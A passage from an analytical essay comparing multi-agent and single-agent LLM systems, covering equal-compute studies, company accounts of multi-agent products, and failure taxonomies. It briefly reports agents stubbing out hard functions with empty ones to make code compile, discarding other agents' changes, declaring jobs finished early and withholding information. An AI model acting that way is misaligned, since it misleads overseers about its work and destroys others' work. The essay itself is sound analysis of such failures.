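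The result depends on which tokens count toward the compute budget. Tran and Kiela equalized only thinking tokens, so the tokens a model reads don't count. By that measure, if all the output is thinking, the two-round debate uses as much compute as ten samples instead of 20.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also compared debate with voting and measured the tokens each used, running Llama 3.1 8B on 250 questions from the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro. Debate among five copies over three rounds scored 56.7% and used 19,571 tokens per question, while a vote over 16 samples scored 58.1% and used 13,982. The difference in scores could easily be chance, but all five agents ended the debate with the same wrong answer on 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent samples. Agreement after a debate is therefore weaker evidence of a correct answer than agreement among independent samples.

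### Debate is not task decomposition

In a debate, every agent normally receives the whole problem, so the agents duplicate the work instead of dividing it. Evidence that voting beats debate is therefore little help in deciding whether to divide a rail report among ten workers. Tran and Kiela's results for sequential steps and parallel subtasks are more relevant, as are Kim and colleagues' results for centralized teams.

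Even the sequential system is a borderline case. Its workers run one after another, and each sees the question, the plan and the earlier outputs. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi therefore treats it as one long line of thought. Leaving it out changes the average difference between teams and a single agent in Tran and Kiela's study from −0.7 to +0.2 points, which is practically a tie. (Those averages include the problematic budget of 100 tokens.)

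One experiment in the PACE preprint does divide the evidence among agents. In each of its 200 synthetic problems, a group of five agents, again using Llama 3.1 8B, must choose one of four candidates. All five agents see four criteria that favour a wrong candidate. Each also sees two of six other criteria that favour the right one, so the group can find the answer only by pooling what its members know.

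| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per problem |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| One call with all the evidence | 92.5% | 777 |
| Debate, evidence divided | 18.2% | 23,604 |
| Same debate, but with messages from unrelated problems | 24.8% | 34,819 |
| Vote of 5 samples, evidence divided | 7.7% | 3,965 |
| Vote of 30 samples, evidence divided | 1.0% | 23,002 |

Debate did much better than voting here, because voters who all see misleading evidence only confirm one another's mistake. But debate did no better than guessing, which would score 25%, and agents did slightly better with irrelevant messages than with real ones. The agents rarely shared what they knew. Every agent mentioned all of its private criteria in only 6% of the problems. In a smaller test with a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, one call with all the evidence solved all 50 problems, while a team with the evidence divided among its agents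 solved none. That model put 94% of its text into private thinking instead of messages.

The experiment shows how much a group of agents can lose by dividing evidence that would fit in a few hundred tokens. An input that short doesn't need a pipeline, and both models are small. Better models, or instructions to report every criterion, might recover much of the loss.

### When equal tokens is the wrong standard

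Comparing systems at equal tokens makes sense for someone who pays by the token and can wait. A user in a hurry may care more about elapsed time, which the PACE accounting lists separately, along with money, the number of samples and the use of tools. Suppose a model writes 100 tokens a second. One agent that thinks for 10,000 tokens takes 100 seconds. Ten workers writing 1,500 tokens each in parallel, followed by an aggregator writing another 1,500, take 30 seconds. The pipeline is attractive because it uses 65% more tokens to save 70% of the time, a trade that an equal-token comparison would rule out. Kim and colleagues also suggest that using more compute to shorten the wait could make sense in real-time applications.

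Speed is a reason to run agents in parallel but not to have them debate, because each round of a debate has to wait for the one before. Independent samples can all run at once, so a developer who needs fast answers should still compare a team of agents with a vote over independent samples.

Matching token budgets also means little when the input exceeds the context window, because a single pass can't read it all on any budget. The natural comparison is then with a single agent that searches the material or summarizes it along the way, and researchers could give that agent and a team the same number of tokens. Such an agent did slightly better than the recursive models on BrowseComp+, so an oversized input doesn't by itself justify several agents.

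The rail report falls between these cases because it fits in the context window but is long enough for context rot. A useful experiment would give both designs the same thinking budget and lengthen the document until the pipeline overtook the single agent, if it ever did. Tran and Kiela gave their models no documents, Kim and colleagues varied the task and the team but not the input length, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiments used short problems.

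## What developers of multi-agent systems report

Companies that build multi-agent products have published detailed accounts of how their systems work and where they failed. The projects they describe are far larger than anything in the controlled studies. The largest is a web browser with over a million lines of code. But the accounts rarely include a fair comparison with a single agent, and the companies usually earn more when customers run more agents.

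### Anthropic's Research system

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes the Research feature of its Claude models, which searches the web and a user's own files. The system handles a question in five steps:

1. The orchestrator, which Anthropic calls the lead agent, works out an approach. It saves its plan outside its context window, because the system cuts off any context beyond 200,000 tokens.
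2. It starts several subagents, typically three to five at a time, and gives each a part of the question.
3. Each subagent searches on its own, evaluates what it finds, adjusts its next search and reports back.
4. The orchestrator combines the reports and decides whether it needs more research. If it does, it starts more subagents or changes its strategy.
5. A separate citation agent goes through the finished report and the documents, and finds the passage that supports each claim.

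The orchestrator waits for every subagent in a batch to finish. It can't redirect one that is on the wrong track, and the subagents can't coordinate with one another.

On Anthropic's internal research test, a multi-agent system with Claude Opus 4 as the orchestrator and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. One question asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The multi-agent system found the answers by dividing the task among subagents, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed to find them. This question is easy to split because each company's board can be looked up independently.

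### Why the gain doesn't isolate decomposition

The 90.2% is a relative improvement, and Anthropic doesn't report either system's score. If the maximum score is 100%, the single agent scored at most about 53%, but it could have scored far less.

The larger problem is the difference in compute. In Anthropic's data, single agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a multi-agent system uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. These are averages over ordinary use, and the ratio on the internal test may have been different, but Anthropic doesn't report a run in which the single agent had the same token budget as the multi-agent system.

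Anthropic says multi-agent systems work mainly because they use enough tokens on a problem. In its analysis of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Token use, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together explained 95%. Because this is a correlation on a different test, it can't show how much of the 90.2% came from extra tokens. Upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 also improved performance more than doubling the older model's token budget did, so the analysis doesn't mean that tokens matter more than the model.

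One reply is that a single agent may not be able to use four times the tokens well. With a limit of 200,000 tokens, an agent that kept searching would soon lose its early results, while an orchestrator and four subagents could hold a million tokens between them. This was a good reason to use several agents in 2025, but it is weaker now that a single Claude model can take in a million tokens. Smaller windows may still work better because of context rot.

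Gains in speed are easier to attribute to the multi-agent design. Anthropic reports that running subagents in parallel and letting each one use several tools at once together cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions. A single agent could also use several tools at once, so this figure still doesn't isolate the benefit of having several agents.

### Vague instructions and fifty subagents

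Early versions of the system started as many as 50 subagents for a simple question. Some agents searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist, or distracted one another with updates. Others kept going after they had enough results.

Poor delegation caused much of the waste. When the orchestrator told subagents to research the semiconductor shortage without giving more detail, one investigated the 2021 car chip crisis, while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. Anthropic now has the orchestrator give each subagent an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task. Anthropic also wrote rules for how much effort to put into a question. Simple fact-finding gets one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, a comparison gets two to four subagents, and only complex research gets more than ten subagents. People had to write this guidance into the prompt,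 much as researchers in 2022 wrote out decompositions by hand.

As part of the project, Anthropic tried splitting the grading of research reports among several model judges, which assessed different aspects such as factual accuracy and completeness. A single call that graded everything was the most consistent and agreed best with human graders.

Anthropic considered multi-agent systems a poor fit for tasks in which all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another's work. It gave programming as an example, because most coding tasks have fewer parts that can run in parallel than research tasks do, and agents were not yet good at coordinating in real time.

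### Cognition's objection

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, advised developers against multi-agent systems a day before Anthropic published its account. *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025) gives the example of cloning Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between green pipes. One subagent has to build the background and another the bird. The first misunderstands and builds something like Super Mario, and the second makes a bird that moves wrongly, so the final agent has to combine two pieces that don't fit.

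Giving both subagents the original request doesn't fully solve this. In a real product, the request may have developed over a long conversation, and the orchestrator may have read files before it divided the work. Yan therefore recommends sharing an agent's complete history instead of selected messages.

Even then the bird and the background may have clashing styles, because neither subagent can see what the other is doing. Yan argues that actions contain implicit decisions, and that parallel agents make conflicting ones. The missing information doesn't exist when the work is divided, since each subagent creates it as it goes. In the mystery novel, by contrast, the worker had the crucial fact and left it out. Suppose two agents are revising the rail report, and one converts its chapter's costs to 2026 prices while the other uses 2030 prices. Both chapters are correct, but adding up their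 costs gives a meaningless total.

Yan preferred a single agent that does everything in order, with a separate model to compress its history when a task outgrows the context window. He admitted that this compression is hard to get right. He also noted that coding tools were already giving up one form of decomposition. In 2024, a large model often described a change in words and a small model rewrote the file, but slight ambiguities in the description led to wrong edits. By 2025, one model more often did both.

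Anthropic and Cognition disagreed less than the titles of their posts suggest. Anthropic's subagents mostly read, while Yan's examples are mostly about writing. Yan accepted the subagents in Claude Code because at the time they only answered questions and never worked in parallel with the main agent. Both companies also worried about messages losing detail as they pass between agents. jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025) compares this to a game of telephone, as Anthropic had done. To avoid this, Anthropic let subagents save their work as files and pass on only a reference, so the orchestrator didn't have to repeat it.

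### What Cognition changed its mind about

Ten months later, Yan (2026) reported in *Multi-Agents* that some multi-agent designs now worked in Cognition's products. The main rule was that only one agent should write, while the others contribute advice or criticism. He still considered free-form swarms of agents mostly a distraction.

The most successful design pairs the coding agent with a reviewer. The reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes Devin proposes, and about 58% of these are severe. The reviewer works best when it starts with none of the coding agent's context. Yan attributes this partly to context rot, since the coding agent has accumulated hours of history while the reviewer sees only the changes at first. The reviewer also has to work out what the code does without seeing the instructions, so it may question a mistake in the user's request. The coding agent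 then uses its wider knowledge of the task to decide which criticisms to act on.

This is an exception to Yan's advice to share as much context as possible. It resembles factored verification, in which separate calls caught errors that one long check missed. Yan doesn't report how many of the reviewer's findings were false alarms, or how many bugs Devin would have found by rereading its own work with the same number of tokens.

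In a second, less successful experiment, Cognition let SWE-1.5, its small and fast model, ask the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 for help. The small model wasn't good at recognizing when it needed help or deciding what to ask. The arrangement worked better between two frontier models, Claude and GPT, because each could hand over the subtasks that the other did better.

Devin can also divide a large task among several copies of itself under a manager. Managers gave overly detailed instructions based on little information about the code, and wrote them as if the other copies had information they had never received. By default, copies didn't share findings that were relevant to the others. Cognition worked on each of these problems and was still improving the system in April 2026.

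### Parallel agents on one codebase

Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes experiments in early 2026 at Cursor, a code editor company, that let many agents write to the same project. At first, all the agents had equal status and claimed tasks in a shared file, which an agent had to lock before changing. Twenty agents got through about as much work as two or three, because most of them were waiting for the lock. Replacing the locks ended the waiting, but agents still chose small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for anything difficult.

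Cursor then had planners create tasks and workers complete them. A judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. In about a week, this system wrote over a million lines of code for a web browser. The line count measures output rather than quality, but it does show that hundreds of agents can add to one codebase without constant conflicts.

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini used a simpler design with no orchestrator. Sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 built a compiler for the C programming language. An agent claimed a task by creating a small text file. If another agent had already claimed that task, the agent picked a different one, so agents did not queue as they had in Cursor's system.

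This worked while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could work on a different one. When the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, all sixteen hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini used GCC, an established compiler, to make the task divisible. His program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and only a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault was in that selection, so the agents could look for different bugs in different files.

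Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and Carlini needed an extra search procedure to find them. Even at the end, new features often broke old ones, and the compiler's machine code was less efficient than what GCC produces with all optimizations turned off.

### Porting Bun in eleven days

Bun is a program that runs and packages JavaScript code. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. The original had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Sumner discloses in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025 and that he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work.

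The port took 11 days and about 50 workflows, which are programs that start and coordinate agents. At most four workflows ran at once, each with 16 agents, for a peak of about 64 agents. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two others reviewed it for errors, and a fourth applied the corrections. Sumner adds that the reviewers saw only the changes and were told to assume that the code was wrong.

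Within two minutes of the start of the full run, several agents were using commands that temporarily removed or discarded other agents' changes. Sumner banned those commands and divided the agents among four copies of the project. Later, when he asked for code that would compile, some agents replaced the difficult functions with empty ones.

Before the merge, the Rust version passed the entire existing test suite on every platform, with more than a million checks on Linux. The work cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

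This is strong evidence against a general claim that coding parallelizes poorly, but the task was unusually easy to divide:

- The original program had already settled the design, and the agents had to reproduce it as closely as possible.
- Sumner spent three hours with Claude writing a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust. Agents then listed how long each piece of data should stay in memory. These documents made many of the decisions that parallel agents might otherwise have made differently.
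- The code was already in 1,448 files, and an agent could compare each translation with its original.
- The compiler produced about 16,000 error messages, which a program could sort by file and distribute.
- The tests were in TypeScript, a third language, so they worked unchanged on the new version.

The parts of the program with circular dependencies were harder. Before agents could fix the errors there in parallel, Sumner had one workflow decide where the code should go and another move it.

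The port therefore supports Yan's diagnosis but not his advice to rule out designs with parallel writers. Agents can write at the same time if someone makes the shared decisions first. This result may not carry over to a new product, which has no original to copy and whose tests and design also have to be written.

Even here, information was lost between stages. One agent used a temporary value and left a comment that a later phase would replace it. No later phase did, so the number of file names Bun could store fell from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit that real projects exceeded. This was one of 19 known regressions, all since fixed. Most of the others came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

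### How far to trust a developer's account

A single success can disprove a claim that something is impossible, but only if it really happened. Outsiders have checked parts of these accounts. Sumner states that Claude Code has used the Rust version of Bun since June 2026. Willison (2026), a software developer, searched his own installation of Claude Code and found the number of a Bun version that hadn't been released, which supports Sumner's claim. Carlini's compiler is public, and Willison quotes a review by Chris Lattner, a compiler expert, who compares it to a competent textbook implementation.

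The details are less certain. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes hundreds of agents porting Bun in parallel, with 99.8% of the tests passing, whereas Sumner reports a peak of about 64 agents and all tests passing. These differences don't change the overall result, but they are a reason not to base an argument on one figure from an announcement.

These accounts can't establish a success rate, because companies choose which projects to write about. They also can't show that a team was better than one agent, because nobody ran the same project both ways. Sumner compares his port with human engineers, not with a single Claude. The agents wrote 690 million tokens, which would take one agent about 80 days at 100 tokens a second. Running agents in parallel must have saved a lot of time, unless a single agent could have done the work with far fewer tokens. It is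 unknown whether working in parallel also improved the code, and Tran and Kiela's equal-compute results are a reason not to assume it did.

Reports of failure deserve somewhat more trust, because companies have little reason to invent problems with their own products. These reports show that failures such as duplicated searches and overwritten files can happen, but measuring how common each one is requires systematically annotated records.

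### Product practice in late 2026

By November 2026, the kind of workflow Sumner used was generally available in Anthropic's Claude Code. For each task, Claude writes a program that can start tens to hundreds of subagents. The program keeps track of the plan, so the orchestrator doesn't have to write out every assignment. Recursive language models share this advantage.

Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) gives three reasons for using separate contexts. An agent with a long list may declare the job finished too early, for example after 35 of 50 security checks. It tends to prefer its own findings when asked to judge them. It also gradually loses track of the original goal, especially after summarizing its history. The first two problems can occur well within a million-token window, so larger windows alone may not remove the need for subagents. Anthropic presents all three as observations,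 without measurements.

Before writing a report, Claude Code's research feature now has agents try to refute the claims other agents have found. The 2025 system had a citation agent but no refutation step. Anthropic still warns that workflows can use far more tokens and that most ordinary coding tasks don't need a panel of five reviewers.

Anthropic's advice to developers has become more cautious. In January 2026 it published a guide to when multi-agent systems are worthwhile. *Anthropic Shares Multi-Agent AI Framework for Developers* (Coleman, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that these systems typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks, because they duplicate context, exchange messages and summarize results for handoffs. Some teams spent months on elaborate systems and then got equivalent results by improving a single agent's prompt, according to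 a passage quoted in *Claude 블로그 되짚어보기 #77* (panicdev, 2026). In April, Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommended starting with the simplest design that could work.

In October 2026, Anthropic published instructions for merging subagents back into the main agent. The main agent receives information and tools as it needs them instead of delegating. Anthropic says this can improve quality while reducing cost and delay.

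## What annotated records of failed runs show

To find out which failures are common, researchers need complete records of many runs, called traces, and a fixed set of labels to apply to them. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) introduced such a set, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which names 14 kinds of failure. Later studies have applied it to other systems.

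### How the annotators arrived at their labels

The annotators read more than 150 traces from five multi-agent frameworks and, with no preset list of problems, created labels for the ones they found until further traces required no new labels. Traces averaged over 15,000 lines, and each annotator spent more than 20 hours on this stage.

Three annotators then tested whether they would apply the labels in the same way. They labelled five traces independently, compared results and rewrote the definitions, then repeated the test on two new sets of five. To measure agreement they used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

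κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the share of decisions on which two annotators agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random at their usual rate. Perfect agreement gives a κ of 1, and chance agreement gives 0. The correction is important because most labels don't apply to most traces. Two annotators who each tick 15% of the boxes at random will agree on 74.5% of them (0.15² + 0.85²), mainly because both leave most boxes blank. If they actually agree on 89%, κ is only 0.57.

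Agreement between annotators (κ) was only 0.24 in the first round, so the original definitions were too vague. It rose to 0.92 in the second round and 0.84 in the third. The paper's headline figure of 0.88 appears to be the average of these two. If so, it is based on ten traces labelled by people who had just spent hours agreeing on definitions. A test on two held-out frameworks gave 0.79, which is better evidence that the labels work on other systems.

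Cemri and colleagues used OpenAI's o1 as a judge for most of the labelling, and put the definitions and some examples in its prompt. On the third-round traces it agreed with the annotators on 94% of decisions (κ = 0.77). It found 77% of the failures that people had marked, and 83% of the failures it reported were correct. This was a small test, because five traces with 14 labels each give only 70 decisions. The NeurIPS 2025 version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* describes a dataset of more than 1,600 annotated traces from seven frameworks.

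### Fourteen kinds of failure

MAST sorts the failures into three categories. System design covers flaws in the instructions or the architecture, inter-agent misalignment covers breakdowns in coordination, and task verification covers bad or missing checks on the result.

The table gives each failure's share of all failures found, first in the preprint of April 2025 and then in the later version. The later shares for individual failures come from a copy of the taxonomy in Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026), *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, a study of agents that diagnose faults in computer systems. Jha and colleagues present these shares as rates in their own traces, but the category totals are identical to MAST's, so these shares aren't a second measurement. The last column shows whether one agent working alone could fail in the same way, and isn't part of MAST.

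| Category | Failure | April 2025 | Later version | Possible for a single agent? |
| --- | --- | ---: | ---: | --- |
| System design | Disobeying the task specification | 11.0% | 11.8% | Yes |
| System design | Disobeying the role specification | 0.5% | 1.5% | No |
| System design | Repeating steps | 17.1% | 15.7% | Yes |
| System design | Losing conversation history | 3.3% | 2.8% | Yes |
| System design | Not recognizing when to stop | 9.8% | 12.4% | Yes |
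| Misalignment | Restarting the conversation | 2.3% | 2.2% | Perhaps |
| Misalignment | Failing to ask for clarification | 11.7% | 6.8% | Perhaps |
| Misalignment | Drifting away from the task | 7.2% | 7.4% | Yes |
| Misalignment | Withholding information | 1.7% | 0.8% | No |
| Misalignment | Ignoring another agent's input | 0.2% | 1.9% | No |
| Misalignment | Acting against one's own reasoning | 14.0% | 13.2% | Yes |
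| Verification | Stopping too early | 7.8% | 6.2% | Yes |
| Verification | Checking incompletely or not at all | 6.8% | 8.2% | Yes |
| Verification | Checking incorrectly | 6.7% | 9.1% | Yes |

System design rose from 41.8% to 44.2% of failures between the two versions, misalignment fell from 36.9% to 32.3%, and verification rose from 21.3% to 23.5%. A diagram in the preprint shows an even older set of figures, with verification at 31.4%. The shares probably moved because the collection of traces changed. Each framework has its own typical failures (AppWorld's agents tend to stop too early, while OpenManus's repeat steps), so the totals depend on how many traces each one contributes. A difference of a few points between two rows therefore means little.

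ChatDev, a framework that imitates a software company, provides an example of bad system design. A user asked it for a standard version of Wordle, a game with a new five-letter word every day, but its agents wrote a program with a small fixed list. When the researchers explicitly ruled out a fixed list, the agents used one anyway and introduced new bugs.

The example of withheld information comes from AppWorld, in which a supervisor delegates to agents that each operate one app. The supervisor told the phone agent to log in with an email address and password. The app's documentation said the username had to be a phone number, but the phone agent read this and tried the email address anyway. When the login failed, it reported only that the credentials were wrong and asked for the correct ones. It never passed on the phone number requirement to the supervisor, and the task failed after several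 more attempts.

Cemri and colleagues describe a verification failure in which a chess program passed every review in ChatDev but still accepted illegal moves. The reviewing agent had checked things like whether the code compiled and had comments, but had never tested it against the rules of chess.

### Whether one agent would have failed too

MAST doesn't include runs of a single agent on the same tasks, so its counts can't show that dividing the work caused the failures. Only three of its 14 types of failure clearly require more than one agent, and they make up 4.2% of the total in the later version. Adding two doubtful types brings this to 13.2%. One of them is failing to ask for clarification, which is doubtful because a single agent can also fail to ask the user.

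Jha and colleagues applied the same labels to single ReAct agents, which alternate between reasoning and tool calls in one running history. These agents most often failed by repeating steps or acting against their own reasoning, which are also the two most common failures in the later version of MAST. A developer who sees a team of agents repeating steps therefore has no particular reason to blame the use of multiple agents.

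Dividing the work may cause more than 4%, or 13%, of failures. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) distinguishes failures that exist only when agents interact from ordinary failures that interaction makes more or less common. For example, an agent may well repeat a step more often when it can't see that another agent has already done it. To measure such an effect, researchers would have to run one agent and a team on the same tasks, with the same model and tools, and label both sets of traces. Kim and colleagues compared teams with single agents in their study of architectures, but their estimates of error amplification don't come from such labels.

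Annotators using the taxonomy may also miss some failures caused by dividing a task. In the mystery novel example, the worker that leaves out the housekeeper's left hand has followed its instructions and has nothing to indicate that the detail matters. An annotator might label this withheld information or might not see a failure at all. Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that different causes of missing information can look alike in a trace, including an agent ignoring its input and a context that has grown too long. Most of their tasks also involve software, mathematics and apps rather than long documents, so the low share for withheld information is weak evidence that a novel can be summarized in chunks without losing important details.

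MAST deliberately doesn't count inefficiency as a failure if the answer is right. In one AppWorld run, the supervisor and the Spotify agent took ten rounds of conversation to retrieve the first ten songs of a playlist, one at a time, although a single request could have returned all ten. Such inefficiency can multiply cost and running time by ten or more. The duplicated searches in early versions of Anthropic's research system would also often go uncounted under this rule.

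A frequent type of failure may not be harmful. Jha and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 59% of its failed runs but in 71% of its successful ones. Incorrect checking distinguished failed runs from successful ones much better. It occurred in 66% of Gemini's failed runs and 14% of its successful ones. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 94% and 50%. This difference is partly due to how incorrect checking is defined, because if an agent checks a wrong diagnosis and accepts it, the run fails and the check counts as incorrect, whatever caused the wrong diagnosis.

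### Better roles, better checks or better models

Cemri and colleagues tried to repair two of the frameworks, including ChatDev, in which agents play roles such as chief executive, engineer and reviewer to write small programs. Rewriting the role descriptions to enforce the hierarchy among these roles raised ChatDev's success rate by 9.4 percentage points. In a separate change, the researchers added a check of whether the program met the user's overall goals and let the process loop back instead of running straight through, which raised the success rate by 15.6 points. The underlying model, GPT-4o, and the users' requests stayed the same.

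The test had 32 programs, so these gains amount to three and five more correct programs. Cemri and colleagues call the improvements statistically significant, but even if five programs went from wrong to right and none went the other way, chance would produce such a lopsided result about 6% of the time. The larger gain also can't be attributed to the extra check alone, because the loop was added at the same time.

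Similar changes were tested in AG2, where a student agent and an assistant that could run code worked on 200 school mathematics problems. One version had a clearer prompt with a section on verification, and another divided the work among a problem solver, a coder and a verifier. AG2 was already good at these problems and improved only marginally.

These experiments show that a better design helps when the model stays the same. Cemri and colleagues argue from them that better models alone won't make multi-agent systems reliable, comparing such systems to human organizations, which can fail badly even when every member is capable. But the experiments don't test this claim, since a better model could help just as much without any change in design.

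Jha and colleagues' study of single agents provides some evidence on the second point. In their traces, GPT-OSS-120B repeated steps 86 times and Gemini 3 Flash 36 times. Gemini also had fewer failures of most other kinds and was more accurate at diagnosis. So a stronger model reduces these failures but doesn't eliminate them. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the strongest models of late 2025, still abandoned its stated plan in more than half of the cases.

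Their remedy is an unusual decomposition pipeline in which each model call examines one component of a computer system, along with messages about its neighbours, and labels it as healthy, a symptom or the origin of the fault. An ordinary program chooses which component to examine next and keeps the records. Suppose a flash sale overloads a website and its database runs out of memory. A call that sees only the database will label it the origin of the fault. If the labels of neighbouring components change, the program passes them on to the database's call, which examines the evidence again and can then identify the traffic as the cause. In the rail report, a worker that had passed over the assumption of dry ground on page 40 would re-examine it after being told about the borehole survey.

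This design scored on average seven times as high as the ReAct agents on a measure that credits a diagnosis only if the system reaches it in most of its runs. Redesign therefore produced a large gain even with fairly recent models, which supports Cemri and colleagues on the importance of design. But a computer system comes with a map of the dependencies between its components, which the program could use to decide where to send messages, and no such map exists for the rail report.

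The comparison with human organizations is also limited, because a developer can often replace a team of agents with one agent that has the whole project in its context, which a company can't do with its staff. If coordination failures persist as models improve, developers will have as much reason to use a single agent where one is enough as to design teams more carefully.

The failure rates are out of date. MetaGPT and ChatDev date from 2023, and Cemri and colleagues measured the frameworks' success rates with GPT-4o and Claude 3 models. ChatDev succeeded on only a third of a set of programs that included tic-tac-toe and sudoku. By early 2026, Carlini's sixteen agents had written a working C compiler. Jha and colleagues found some of the same kinds of failure in models released a year or more later, so those labels are less dated than the rates.

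### How debates go wrong

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, present a taxonomy for debates among agents. They ran 7,300 debates with three, five or seven agents on questions from medicine, finance, ethics, programming and other fields. The agents were open-weight models ranging in size from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-OSS-120B. Of the debates, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and 3,211 of those lasted more than one round.

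Models did most of the extracting and grouping of the errors. To check the resulting taxonomy, three people annotated each of 200 failed debates, at first without seeing it. The taxonomy had a specific label for 93.4% of the errors they described.

Unlike Cemri and colleagues, Pitre and colleagues also annotated 500 debates that ended correctly, and they found at least one error in 91.2% of these. The table gives the share of debates in which each type of error occurred. The last two rows are subtypes of the errors above them.

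| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Use of tools and evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Coordination | 14% | 53% |
| Reaching agreement | 51% | 93% |
| Correcting earlier mistakes | 37% | 94% |
| Agreeing too early | 20% | 71% |
| Keeping a wrong framing after a correction | 8% | 60% |

Pitre and colleagues conclude that agents in failed debates are worse at recovering from reasoning mistakes than agents in successful ones, but don't make more of them. This is plausible, but part of the gap is true by definition, since a debate that ends with a wrong answer is one in which the agents didn't correct it. Also, the model that labelled the debates was told which ones had failed, but wasn't told the outcome of the successful ones. This may have led it to find more to criticize in the failed debates.

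The comparisons between designs are stronger evidence because each used the same questions and changed only one feature. Letting agents retrieve evidence cut the failure rate on multi-hop questions from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the number of agents from three to seven made no significant difference. Larger groups made fewer reasoning errors but more often overruled a minority that had the right answer. Assigning explicit roles had no detectable effect, and adding a supervisor made groups change their answers less often without making them more accurate. As in Ought's work on scientific papers, giving the model the right passages helped far more than rearranging the calls.

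Their data also allow a rough check on whether debate improves accuracy. Across six of the datasets combined, the majority was right before discussion in about 39% of debates, and the final answer was right in about 56%. Accuracy rose by 11 to 20 percentage points on four datasets and by much more on medical questions, where agents could consult textbooks. On ethical judgments, discussion lowered accuracy by nine points.

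This may not contradict Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's finding that a vote usually does as well as a debate, because the comparison didn't use equal compute. In some runs the agents also had access to tools, so some of the improvement may have come from those rather than the discussion. And if three agents start with three different answers, there is no majority answer to compare with the final one.

### Finding the agent and the step responsible

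After a failed run, a developer usually wants to know which agent made the decisive mistake and when. Researchers call this problem failure attribution, and Pitre and colleagues list several benchmarks for it. One, by Shaokun Zhang and others (2025), covers 127 multi-agent systems and tests whether a method can identify the responsible agent and the decisive step. In another, Yeonjun In and others (2026) question whether looking for a single root cause is the right approach.

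The failed phone login illustrates their doubt. The supervisor gave the phone agent an email address, which was the wrong kind of username. The phone agent had the documentation but used the address anyway. It then didn't mention the correct format in its report, and the supervisor didn't ask. Cemri and colleagues classify the case as withheld information, which places the error in the phone agent's report, but correcting any of the earlier steps would also have prevented the failure. An accuracy score for attribution counts only one of these answers as correct.

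*MAESTRO* (2026), a suite of tests for multi-agent systems, reports that faulty runs often finish without an error message, so a program can't find the failure just by looking for the step that crashed. *MAESTRO* also gave three judge models the final response and the correct answer, and the judges disagreed about what kind of failure had occurred.

Even repeated labelling with nearly the same instructions gives somewhat different results. Pitre and colleagues had a model label 304 debates twice for premature agreement, using almost identical definitions. The two sets of labels agreed on 81.2% of the debates, with a κ of only 0.62. Where both found the error, they placed its start in the same round 80.6% of the time. Most of these debates had five rounds or fewer, so finding the exact step where an error starts in a trace of 15,000 lines is presumably much harder.

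The researchers also tried to predict errors one round before they began, using changes in the agents' answers and stated confidence but not the text the agents wrote. Their predictions of premature agreement were correct for 66% of debates, compared with 56% if they had never predicted it. Predictions were more accurate for debates in which an agent declined to answer and then failed to recover (89%, compared with 69% for never predicting it), probably because an agent that declines to answer is easy to spot.

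Ought's developers could more easily find the faulty step in their pipeline for scientific papers because each call had one narrow job. A person could look at a call's input and output and decide whether it had done that job. In a free conversation among agents, responsibility for a step can be shared or never assigned, and then even a complete record of who wrote what doesn't show which agent was at fault.

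## What longer context windows leave of the case for factored cognition

Longer context windows weaken the capability motive for factored cognition more than the oversight motive. Splitting a task into a tree of small steps is less necessary when a model can process several novels' worth of text at once, but the people who check its conclusions still read at the same speed.

### What a bigger window changes

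How much of the capability motive remains depends on how well models use their context windows. GPT-5 did better as a recursive language model than in a single pass, even on inputs that filled only a small part of its window, so splitting was still clearly useful in 2025. Newer models may have changed that. On short prompts, where context rot was not a factor, a single agent mostly did better in Tran and Kiela's equal-compute tests.

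Some of the original reasons for small steps were unrelated to the length of a model's context window. Ought wanted to train models on records of people deliberating, and the only concrete way it knew to collect them was to have people take explicit actions in narrow contexts. Its thought experiment also limited a person's time, to 15 minutes, rather than the amount of text.

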